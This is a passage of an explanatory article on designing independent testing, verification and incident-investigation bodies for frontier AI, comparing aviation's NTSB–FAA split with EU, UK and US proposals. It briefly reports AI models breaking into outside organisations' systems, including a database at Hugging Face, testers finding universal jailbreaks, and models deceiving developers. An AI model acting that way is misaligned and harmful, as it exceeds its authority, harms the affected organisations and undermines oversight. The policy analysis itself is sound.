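# Independent advisory and inquiry bodies for frontier AI, kept separate from enforcement

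## Advice, investigation and enforcement: the roles and the bodies

An independent advisory or inquiry body is a public body that studies a dangerous technology, tests it or investigates its accidents, but has no power to punish anyone or stop anything. Aviation has had such bodies for decades. In 2023, governments began to set up similar bodies for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The design of these bodies became an active political issue in 2026, after AI systems broke into the computers of several outside organisations.

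A developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Much of what outsiders know about those models comes from model evaluation, which means structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Evaluation used to mean checking answers, but many models now work as agents, which carry out long chains of steps without a person prompting each one, and an agent's final answer alone can be misleading. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor says in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) that an evaluator who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake it made on the way.

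### One collision and four roles

On the evening of January 29, 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter flying south along the Potomac River in Washington collided with a regional jet that was turning to land at Reagan National Airport. PSA Airlines was operating the jet for American Airlines. The collision happened less than 300 feet above the water and killed all 67 people on board the two aircraft.

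PSA Airlines and the Army operated the aircraft and held much of the evidence about how they did so. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, was responsible for finding the cause. Homendy (2026), who chairs the NTSB, described it in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* as an independent agency that Congress has charged with establishing the facts and the probable cause. In her account of the last two minutes, one controller was working two positions at once, with up to 12 aircraft on his frequency. About 20 seconds before the collision, he told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but they never heard the words "pass behind that" because someone in the helicopter had pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds.

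The investigators asked why a helicopter route ran underneath a landing path at all, whereas an inquiry looking for someone to blame could have stopped with the controller or the crew. The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, which had put the route there, had not regularly reviewed it, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, including 33 for the FAA and eight for the Army, but it could not order either of them to act.

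The FAA was responsible for changing the rules. In January 2026 it permanently restricted helicopter flights in that stretch of airspace through an interim final rule, *Flight Restrictions in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport (DCA)* (2026). The rule appeared four days before the board's final meeting, so it cannot have been a response to the 50 recommendations. AIN's *FAA Makes KDCA Helicopter Restrictions Permanent* (2026) explains that it put into effect an urgent recommendation the NTSB had made in March 2025 and made temporary restrictions permanent. The FAA acted on that advice fairly quickly, but 67 people had just died, and the NTSB found that before the crash the FAA had failed to act in time on data about repeated close encounters and on warnings from its own local controllers.

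Legal liability was left to a court. Families of some of the dead sued American Airlines and the federal government, and in December 2025 the Justice Department admitted that the government had owed the victims a duty of care and had breached it (CBS News, 2025). A federal judge had by then set a trial for April 2027, according to The Independent's *Trial date set for deadliest US air disaster*. The government's filing described how the helicopter crew failed to keep a safe distance by eye. That is compatible with the NTSB's finding about the route, because the two proceedings have different purposes. The court decides who owed what to whom, while the NTSB conducts a no-fault investigation, which assigns no legal blame or liability but identifies causes and what has to change to prevent similar deaths.

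The Army also investigated itself. According to Elbalad News' *لم ينجُ أحد*, an Arabic article relaying a document that Politico had obtained, Lieutenant General Michael McCurry concluded that failures at every level of air traffic management caused the collision, which put the main fault on another organisation, the FAA. He may well be right, since the NTSB also put the FAA first, and he endorsed a recommendation about the Army's own safety management. But it was the NTSB, the outside investigator, that publicly faulted the Army for not monitoring flight data on helicopters near major airports, so that routine flights above the permitted altitude went unnoticed. Some of the victims' families had to demand the release of the Army's 50-page document.

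### What separates a regulator from an adviser

Enforcement is the use of legal power to order, forbid, fine, license or stop. A regulator, such as the FAA, is a public body that sets or applies binding rules and can enforce them. An advisory body gives findings or recommendations that nobody has a legal duty to follow. An inquiry body, such as the NTSB, is an advisory body that investigates particular events and reports on their causes.

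The distinction between advice and enforcement depends on what a body can do to someone who ignores it. It doesn't depend on expertise, since a regulator may employ excellent scientists, or on tone, since the NTSB's findings about the FAA were advice despite being extremely harsh.

### Three kinds of advisory work

Some advisory bodies convene experts to review published science and report what the evidence supports and where it is thin. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the familiar model. In the US, AP reports, President Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Work of this kind has the advantage of not needing any company's permission, but it can only cover what has been published, and much about frontier AI is unpublished. According to the opinion piece *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026),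 nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power is in private hands, and nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector.

Testing produces evidence that nobody had before. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and is not a regulator, summarised two years of its testing in December 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists the main results. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025. The time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The department added that the report was not meant to make policy recommendations,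 so AISI's advisory role here was limited to providing measurements from which others could draw conclusions. These measurements become outdated when the next model arrives, so testers need repeated access, which somebody has to grant.

An investigation after something has gone wrong needs logs, internal messages and people willing to talk. In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's models got into the production database. A panel reading the published literature could not establish how this happened or that such models were capable of it. A tester could have established the capability beforehand. An investigator has to establish what the models did, in what order, and why nobody at OpenAI stopped them.

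### Three degrees of separation

An adviser is closest to enforcement when it sits inside the regulator. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and evaluation, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). This arrangement is quick because the adviser's colleagues can act on a worrying result. But a developer who confides in the adviser is also confiding in the enforcer. Internal investigators may also have to blame their own employer. The FAA had placed the route involved in the Potomac collision, so a team of FAA employees would have had to name the agency as the cause of 67 deaths. They might have done so, but it seems unwise to build a system that relies on it.

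A separate body under the same minister is one step more independent of the regulator. It has its own staff and head, but the same minister answers for both bodies. This would not have been independent enough in the Potomac case either, since the FAA belongs to the Department of Transportation and the NTSB addressed recommendations to the department as well as to the FAA.

Furthest out is a body answerable to the legislature. Congress gave the NTSB its mandate, and it was to a congressional committee that Homendy handed the full analysis of the collision, days before the final report came out. A minister who dislikes a finding then has a harder time keeping it in a drawer. (How much harder depends on who appoints the members and who pays them.)

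A body that is separate from enforcement may still not be independent of industry. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the federal government, has no enforcement powers. Hatheway argues that it is not independent of industry influence, because it works through voluntary agreements with developers and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She would prefer a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power and stable funding. That would end one kind of dependence, but it would not by itself give the institutes a right to see information that developers want to keep private.

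### The EU, the UK and the US in December 2026

The EU has the only regulator for frontier models at national level or above. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). For the first year, the Commission could not fine providers for breaking these rules. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then, and that providers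 whose models carry "systemic risk" (the Act's category for the most capable ones) got additional questions.

The newest EU prohibition, in force since December 2, covers AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. It is not aimed at frontier models in particular, but it shows how large the penalties can be. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines reach €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, and that national authorities share enforcement with the AI Office.

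The EU also has purely advisory bodies alongside this regulator. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whose subjects include systemic risks and evaluation methods, and an Advisory Forum drawn from academia, civil society and industry. Members serve two-year terms. They cannot fine anyone, but they are otherwise close to enforcement, because the Commission appointed them and they advise its AI Office and national authorities. For providers of general-purpose models, the main voluntary choice left in the EU is how to comply. They can sign the Code of Practice or meet the same obligations in another way.

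The UK is in nearly the opposite position, with a well-regarded tester but no frontier AI regulator. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* (2026) notes that the country still has no comprehensive AI law, and that a private member's bill to ban superintelligence, due for its second reading on November 13, has little chance of passing. Existing regulators keep their powers within their own fields. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, supervises AI developers' compliance with it and said in August that it was monitoring the hacking incidents, according to ITPro's *Reports* (2026). AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (2026). In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing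 the latest generation, after a period when the US government had kept such models from foreign testers.

Narayan also promised changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) reports that they would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not), and ensure that someone can properly review the serious ones. This is the closest that British plans come to an inquiry function. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (2026), Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, criticised the announcement for offering "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also pointed out that the reporting duty might fall only on operators of essential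 services affected by an incident. In the same speech, Narayan asked developers not to release a system whose risks they cannot control.

No US federal body specifically regulates frontier models. According to Hatheway, the White House issued an executive order in December 2025 to combat state AI regulation, so state law is contested. CAISI does the federal testing, and by May 2026 it had voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. AP reported in November that CAISI had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some people think this could bring the center more money and standing, while critics fear that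 the White House will soften or suppress its findings. The center also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence".

That change of vocabulary came with an executive order of September 29, which places no obligations on companies. On the same day, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on internal controls and audits. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note, stresses that the accord is voluntary but adds that such promises can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A court might then give the accord some legal force. The administration's framework for testing frontier models is also voluntary. In September, a month after the White House had finalised the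 framework, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it had still not released the text.

The newest American body is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It is advisory by the definitions above, and has 120 days to deliver a report to the president. But one vice chair is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court, and the vice president and the defense secretary are also members. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), the task force's reported charter includes considering whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards.

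## The functions a frontier AI regulator needs, and which can be placed elsewhere

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues gave an early list of the building blocks for regulating frontier AI: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that governments can see what developers are doing, and a mechanism for making developers comply. They considered industry self-regulation a useful first step but didn't think it would be enough, so they discussed giving a supervisory authority enforcement powers or requiring developers to hold a licence. Their proposed standards included risk assessments before a model's release, outside scrutiny, and monitoring after release.

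Regulating frontier AI involves eight functions: setting standards, registering developers, receiving reports, testing models, verifying companies' claims, investigating incidents, approving or halting a model, and punishing breaches. A single agency could do all eight, but most proposals from 2026 divide them among several bodies.

In November 2026 a committee of British MPs came at the subject from the other end, by listing what the UK lacks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps:

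1. The UK has not defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is tolerable.
2. No public body has a statutory power to obtain access to models.
3. Developers' safety claims go without independent verification.
4. Controls on training, containment and the internal use of unreleased models are too weak.
5. Developers do not have to produce safety evidence before a release.
6. They do not have to report incidents either.
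7. No public body has adequate powers to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download.
9. The rules on liability and compensation are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Half of these gaps concern evidence: access, verification, safety evidence before release, incident reports and whistleblowers. Parliament could close them by placing duties on developers and their managers, without giving AISI any power to stop a model. Closing the gap on halting deployment does mean giving somebody that power. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs want to keep AISI as an adviser and create a separate regulator that could require independent verification,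 pause high-risk training, prohibit a release and suspend services. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and ministers would decide what risks society should accept.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called for a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, arguing that British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor prevent a release. The government has not yet agreed. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four safeguards, including incident reporting by developers and assessment by independent experts, but no new regulator (International Business Times UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*).

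### Setting standards and registering developers

A safety standard is a written requirement, such as a duty to test a model's hacking ability before staff use it internally. Writing one requires knowing what models can do and what has gone wrong with them, and deciding how much risk is acceptable. An adviser can draft a standard because drafting takes expertise but no legal power, though only a statute or a regulator can make it binding. AISI should soon publish proposed international technical standards, according to International Business Times UK.

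The decision about acceptable risk is harder to place outside the regulator, because the people who bear the risk cannot vote a technical committee out of office. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would nonetheless have private verifiers, licensed by the government, judge whether the largest developers' precautions are acceptable. Precautions are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer can try to estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but whether faster medical research is worth that chance is a political question, and it seems odd to give it to a private verifier.

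Many of the measurements that a standard would refer to do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal regulation for working out how to override state laws far more fully than the measurement methods, the risk thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. The missing measurements would be a problem for a new regulator and for any adviser who took over the drafting of standards.

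Registration is simpler. Companies above a certain size file their names, owners and contact details, creating a list of who has to follow the rules. Any office that can run a database could keep the list, but the law has to punish companies that stay off it, or only willing companies would register. The FRONTIER Act would charge a large developer $10,000 for each day it built or operated a frontier model without a current filing.

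Whoever sets the registration threshold also decides who is exempt from the rules. The bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would start at 10²⁵, a tenth as much, but only for companies whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research tops $1 billion. Anthropic adds that dangerous models may take less computing power to train over time. The bill, however, would let officials raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) would leave the threshold to a government supervisor, because an industry body could set it to suit its existing members.

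### Receiving incident reports

An incident report is usually one company's account of one event. An office that collects enough of them can notice patterns and warn other developers. The law has to require companies to report incidents and penalize those that don't, but a different office can impose the penalties, and people may well tell more to an office that can't punish them.

The FRONTIER Act would only partly keep these roles apart. Developers would have to report a "critical safety incident" to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the same reports, and those who did could also sue developers for breaking the bill's transparency rules.

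Anthropic would allow 15 days. It would also count a loss of control over a model as an incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury, whereas the bill counts any loss of control. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's production database without any reported injuries. The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report this, but under Anthropic's definition the event would have had to qualify on other grounds, such as the models having deceived their developer in a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe. A definition this narrow would exclude many of the near misses from which an investigator could learn most.

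### Testing models and verifying claims

A tester needs the model, computing power and people who know how to probe it, and produces measurements. The legal power involved is a right of access. Gadinis (2026) mentions in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that AISI received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a universal jailbreak and published the result. AISI did this without the power to fine OpenAI, so a body without enforcement powers can do the testing, at least while developers cooperate. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time.

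Verification concerns the company's conduct more than the model's. The verifier compares a company's claims with its internal records and gives an opinion on whether the claims are true. This requires a right to see those records and a penalty for lying. Auditors check company accounts on roughly these terms without the power to fine anyone.

California has required AI companies to make safety disclosures first, with checks to come later. Since January 2026, its frontier AI law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that because companies hold most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get the power to verify what the companies say.

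The state still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how to sort incoming incident reports. The level of detail matters a lot for verification, because an auditor will struggle to show that a company broke its promise if it promised only "appropriate testing". Ziosi and her co-authors want California to strengthen the organisations that do evaluations and assessments, and Gadinis complains that nobody independent checks whether the companies followed their own procedures. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so they may well face the same problems.

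One reason verification lags behind is political. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice had become law. A law that tells companies to do what they already do passes easily, but most of its value depends on someone checking that they comply.

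The White House accord of September 29 relies on an outside auditor for this. The accord is voluntary, so if a company refused to show its auditor an embarrassing file, the auditor could complain or resign but would have no statute to invoke. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the accord advocated steps similar to his own plan for embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with much the same access as employees. Anthropic, which he runs, announced this autumn that it had given such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team probably has better access than most auditors, but Anthropic could withdraw it.

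The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of private checks. Every large developer would hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. The verifier would have a right to unredacted records, systems and staff. It could not punish a developer that refused access, but the Attorney General could go to court to seek up to $1 million for each day of refusal. This seems the most promising way to separate verification from enforcement, since the verifier can insist on seeing a document without having to threaten penalties itself.

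### Investigating incidents

To work out what caused an event from logs, messages and testimony, an investigator needs the power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. A body can have this power without being able to fine a company or ground its product, so investigation can be placed outside the regulator. There was good reason for this separation after the Potomac collision, because the aviation regulator turned out to be one of the causes.

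The 2026 plans for regulators give this function little space. Anthropic's framework provides for incident reports but has no investigator to follow them up. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review developers' reports and could order a new assessment by a licensed verifier after an incident. Congress would get an annual summary of aggregated incidents, without the companies' names. If the NTSB worked like this, the public would learn once a year how many aircraft had crashed, but not that the FAA had run a helicopter route underneath a landing path. Thomas's examiners would look for rule violations, which is a different task from investigating incidents, because an incident can happen even when everyone has followed the rules. Senator Edward Markey has proposed a separate investigation board for AI.

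### Approving or halting a model, and punishing breaches

Halting a model requires evidence of danger and an order that the company must obey. An advisory body can supply the evidence but cannot give the order, so the power to halt a model must stay with a body that has enforcement powers. The British MPs want this power to cover training and testing as well as release, because a model can do damage before it is released.

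Requiring approval is stricter than allowing an agency to halt a release, because a model that needs approval stays unreleased until somebody is satisfied that it is safe. If the agency can only halt releases, the model goes out unless the agency makes its case in time. The difference is largest for models with published weights, because an order to withdraw one doesn't remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

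The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if he finds an imminent catastrophic risk. His order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. He must put the factual basis in writing and consult the Under Secretary, whose agreement he doesn't need. A licensed verifier who discovers such a risk must refer it to him within 72 hours, but the Secretary, a politician, makes the finding and issues the order.

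The US government has already halted a frontier model without any such law. Thomas recounts that after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. Thomas thinks that by late July neither the developers nor the government believed in this improvised approach.

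Punishment requires proof of a breach, a statute that sets the penalty, and usually a court. An advisory body cannot take on this function, but it can be kept separate from rule-writing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would write the regulations and license the verifiers, while the Attorney General and participating state attorneys general would sue for the penalties.

### Where four proposals put each function

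Dario Amodei wants a government agency modelled on the FAA. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Hassabis and other supporters of such a body have said little about its membership, audits and sanctions, but Thomas has worked these out. The FRONTIER Act depends on licensed verifiers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want separate, separately funded organisations for three tasks: writing safety specifications, building the shared testing tools, and evaluating the models.

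| Function | Amodei's agency | FINRA-style body | FRONTIER Act | Three-way separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Developers write their own frameworks; the agency can add guidance | The industry-funded body, with a supervisor's approval | Commerce Department sets minimum requirements | A body with no industry money |
| Registering developers | Yearly certification to the agency | Compulsory membership | Commerce Department | Outside the three tasks |
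| Receiving reports | The agency, within 15 days | Company safety officers alert the body's board | Commerce Department, within 72 hours | Outside the three tasks |
| Testing models | Developers and an independent evaluator; perhaps government later | The body, up to 30 days before release | Developers and third parties | Separate evaluators, using tools that industry pays for |
| Verifying claims | Independent evaluator publishes a review | The body's examiners | Yearly auditor and licensed verifier | Separate evaluators |
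| Investigating incidents | No separate investigator | Examiners look for violations | Commerce Department reviews reports and can order an assessment | Outside the three tasks |
| Approving or halting | The agency, perhaps only through a court | Passing tests becomes a condition of release; the supervisor can suspend later | Secretary of Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk | Outside the three tasks |
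| Punishing breaches | The agency seeks civil penalties | Light sanctions from the body, large fines from the supervisor | Attorney General and state attorneys general | Outside the three tasks |

### The aviation-style agency

Anthropic used to campaign mainly for disclosure rules, but in June 2026 Amodei wrote that these were no longer enough. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that his main evidence was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability had alarmed the cybersecurity world, and that he expected biological risks to follow. Turan's *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (2026) reports his argument that frontier models should undergo technical testing, as aircraft do, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that fails.

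The case for giving an agency the final word over releases is that competing companies have strong reasons to release early, and an adviser's warning may not outweigh them. The agency can make every company wait on the same terms. It can also collect reports from all of them and act on those reports.

Anthropic's detailed framework is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. The agency would check published risk reports and independent evaluations for four kinds of violation: missing documents, an unqualified or biased evaluator, an evaluator without enough time or access, and a finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. One optional safeguard against overreach would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Under that rule, if the agency's engineers thought a model was dangerous but the evaluator had passed it, the agency could act only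 if it found fault with the evaluation or the paperwork. The evaluator's opinion would come close to deciding whether the model is released.

There is also something missing from the comparison, since Amodei's plan borrows the FAA but has no counterpart to the NTSB.

Amodei published a longer outline on November 30. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it adds a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down would not be enough, and pointed to the bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to ban superintelligent AI. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. So far his principles are an outline for legislation, though Anthropic has begun following some of them voluntarily.

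### The industry-funded body

Hassabis published his plan on July 14. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the US.

The argument for this design is mostly about speed and pay. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, which Congress will not let a civil servant earn, and he expects industry experts to write rules faster than an agency would. Members would also want the body to scrutinise their rivals. To stop them from capturing it, he would give independent governors a majority of two or three seats and raise the budget through a levy on providers of computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold its share. (Google provides computing power and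 also develops frontier models, so the levy would not separate the two completely.)

Such a body's rules would have the force of law, and it could sanction its members, so it would not be advisory. This design therefore gives some enforcement power to a private organisation, unlike AISI, which is public and has none. A government supervisor would still have to approve each rule, because American constitutional doctrine does not allow a private group to make binding law alone.

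Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think that a body of this kind could be reasonable, but they worry about how it would be funded. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the ratings lost the public's trust. They also doubt that governments in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. Both objections seem stronger for testing and standards than for registration, where a biased official has less room to do harm.

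By late July the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Thomas reports that the body would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, but Gadinis wrote in September that it would report to a Treasury official. Hassabis wanted a body operating before the end of the year. In December the US still had no such regulator, and the administration's main agreement with the companies was the voluntary accord.

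### Licensed verifiers and separate functions

The strength of the FRONTIER Act is that the private verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about the recommendations, and the verifier has a week to say whether that is adequate. The verifier has a good reason to write problems down, because it can lose its licence if models it has assessed turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

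Other incentives encourage leniency. Developers choose among licensed verifiers, so a verifier known to be strict may find few customers. The bill would also make verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where a victim can prove willful misconduct. In its own framework, Anthropic suggests that instead of letting developers choose their evaluators, the government should rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random.

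There may also be too few verifiers. The largest developers would not have to retain one until a year after the government licenses the first one able to take on work. The bill would require Congress's auditors to report each year on the number and independence of verifiers, so its drafters evidently expected problems with both.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had earlier released a draft that would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* called this perhaps the draft's most controversial provision. Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation* (2026) reports that the bill was introduced in the House on July 23 as H.R. 9925 and lists it as under deliberation.

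Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy published their proposal on the same day. They want to keep AI companies' money from influencing the definitions of "safe" and "tested". The companies would instead pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an engineering consortium such as MLCommons. This is sensible because every evaluator who uses a tool can check its results, which makes bias easier to detect in a tool than in a definition. The FRONTIER Act adopts only part of their proposal. It separates the government's minimum requirements from the verifiers' assessments, but each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence, and would then work for the company it was assessing. Neither the bill nor the accord carries out the separation they recommend.

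### The argument from presidential control

In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, concludes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, and that a new AI agency would too. A president could then fire an official who blocked a favoured company's model, or who refused to block a rival's. Gadinis thinks this rules out both Amodei's kind of agency and the Treasury's version of FINRA, because each gives the last word to a federal official whom the president can dismiss.

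He proposes that an independent board write a standard for frontier developers and that a corps of auditors check each company against it. His precedent is accounting, where the profession set up an international committee in 1973 to write standards and ran it as a club for a quarter of a century. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it reformed. In 2001 a new board took over, separate from the industry that paid for it, with full-time members who had left their firms. Since 2009 a group of public authorities has been able to veto appointments to the board but has no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

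This is good evidence that standards and verification can move out of government, but weaker evidence that they can work without government backing. The club reformed because a regulator withheld recognition, and companies follow the standards because the law in those 140 jurisdictions requires it. An AI standards board would need the same backing, which in the US would come from officials whom the president can remove.

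Thomas starts from the same judgment and favors the FINRA model. He accepts that any supervising agency will now follow the party in power, so he looks for independence in the private body's board. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The supervisor could still reject the board's rules, or write its own where the board failed to act, so a determined president would keep considerable influence. But using that influence would require published decisions that a court can review, which is harder than dismissing someone.

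## How independence is written into law: appointment, tenure, money and mandate

A regulator that investigates an accident may have to examine its own conduct, because it may have approved the design, written the rule that everyone followed, or failed to act on a warning. Even honest investigators can have trouble with this. Somebody has to decide which questions come first and when to stop asking, and it is easier to give a superior a report that traces the accident to the pilot than one that implicates the superior. If the regulator clears itself, even after an honest investigation, outsiders can't easily tell whether it reached that finding because it was correct or because it was convenient.

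The same difficulty will arise with frontier AI as governments test more models. Suppose CAISI tests a model, finds nothing alarming, and the model later breaks into a hospital's network. CAISI's staff would know the model better than almost anyone outside the developer, but they would also have a stake in whether someone should have foreseen the break-in.

### US aviation from 1926 to 1975

The US Department of Commerce originally licensed pilots, ran the radio beacons that guided them, and investigated their crashes, all under the Air Commerce Act of 1926. In May 1935 a TWA airliner crashed in Missouri and killed Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The department's Bureau of Air Commerce accused the airline of breaking safety rules, and the airline blamed the bureau's beacons. A Senate committee led by Royal Copeland then published a scathing report on the bureau.

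The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 gave accident investigation to a three-member Air Safety Board and required one member to be a working airline pilot. The board could recommend changes but not order them. It was part of the Civil Aeronautics Authority, the new regulator, though the Act required it to work independently.

The board lasted less than two years. At the end of June 1940, a reorganisation plan from President Franklin Roosevelt abolished it and gave its investigations to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote the safety rules. The House voted to block the plan, but the Senate, whose agreement was also needed, did not. American airlines had by then gone more than a year without a fatal crash, so a separate investigator may have seemed unnecessary. Two months after the change, an airliner crashed at Lovettsville, Virginia, killing all 25 people on board, including another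 senator, and the Civil Aeronautics Board investigated.

Congress separated the functions again in stages. In 1958 it moved the writing of safety rules to what became the FAA and left investigations where they were. In 1967 investigations went to the new NTSB, which made its own findings but depended for money and office services on the Department of Transportation, which also included the FAA.

In March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing 346 people. Another DC-10 had lost a cargo door in 1972, and the NTSB had recommended a fix, but the FAA had settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 removed the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, effective April 1, 1975. Congress reasoned in the Act that a body whose conclusions might embarrass other agencies had to be "totally separate and independent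 from any other department, bureau, commission, or agency".

### A review board without a statute

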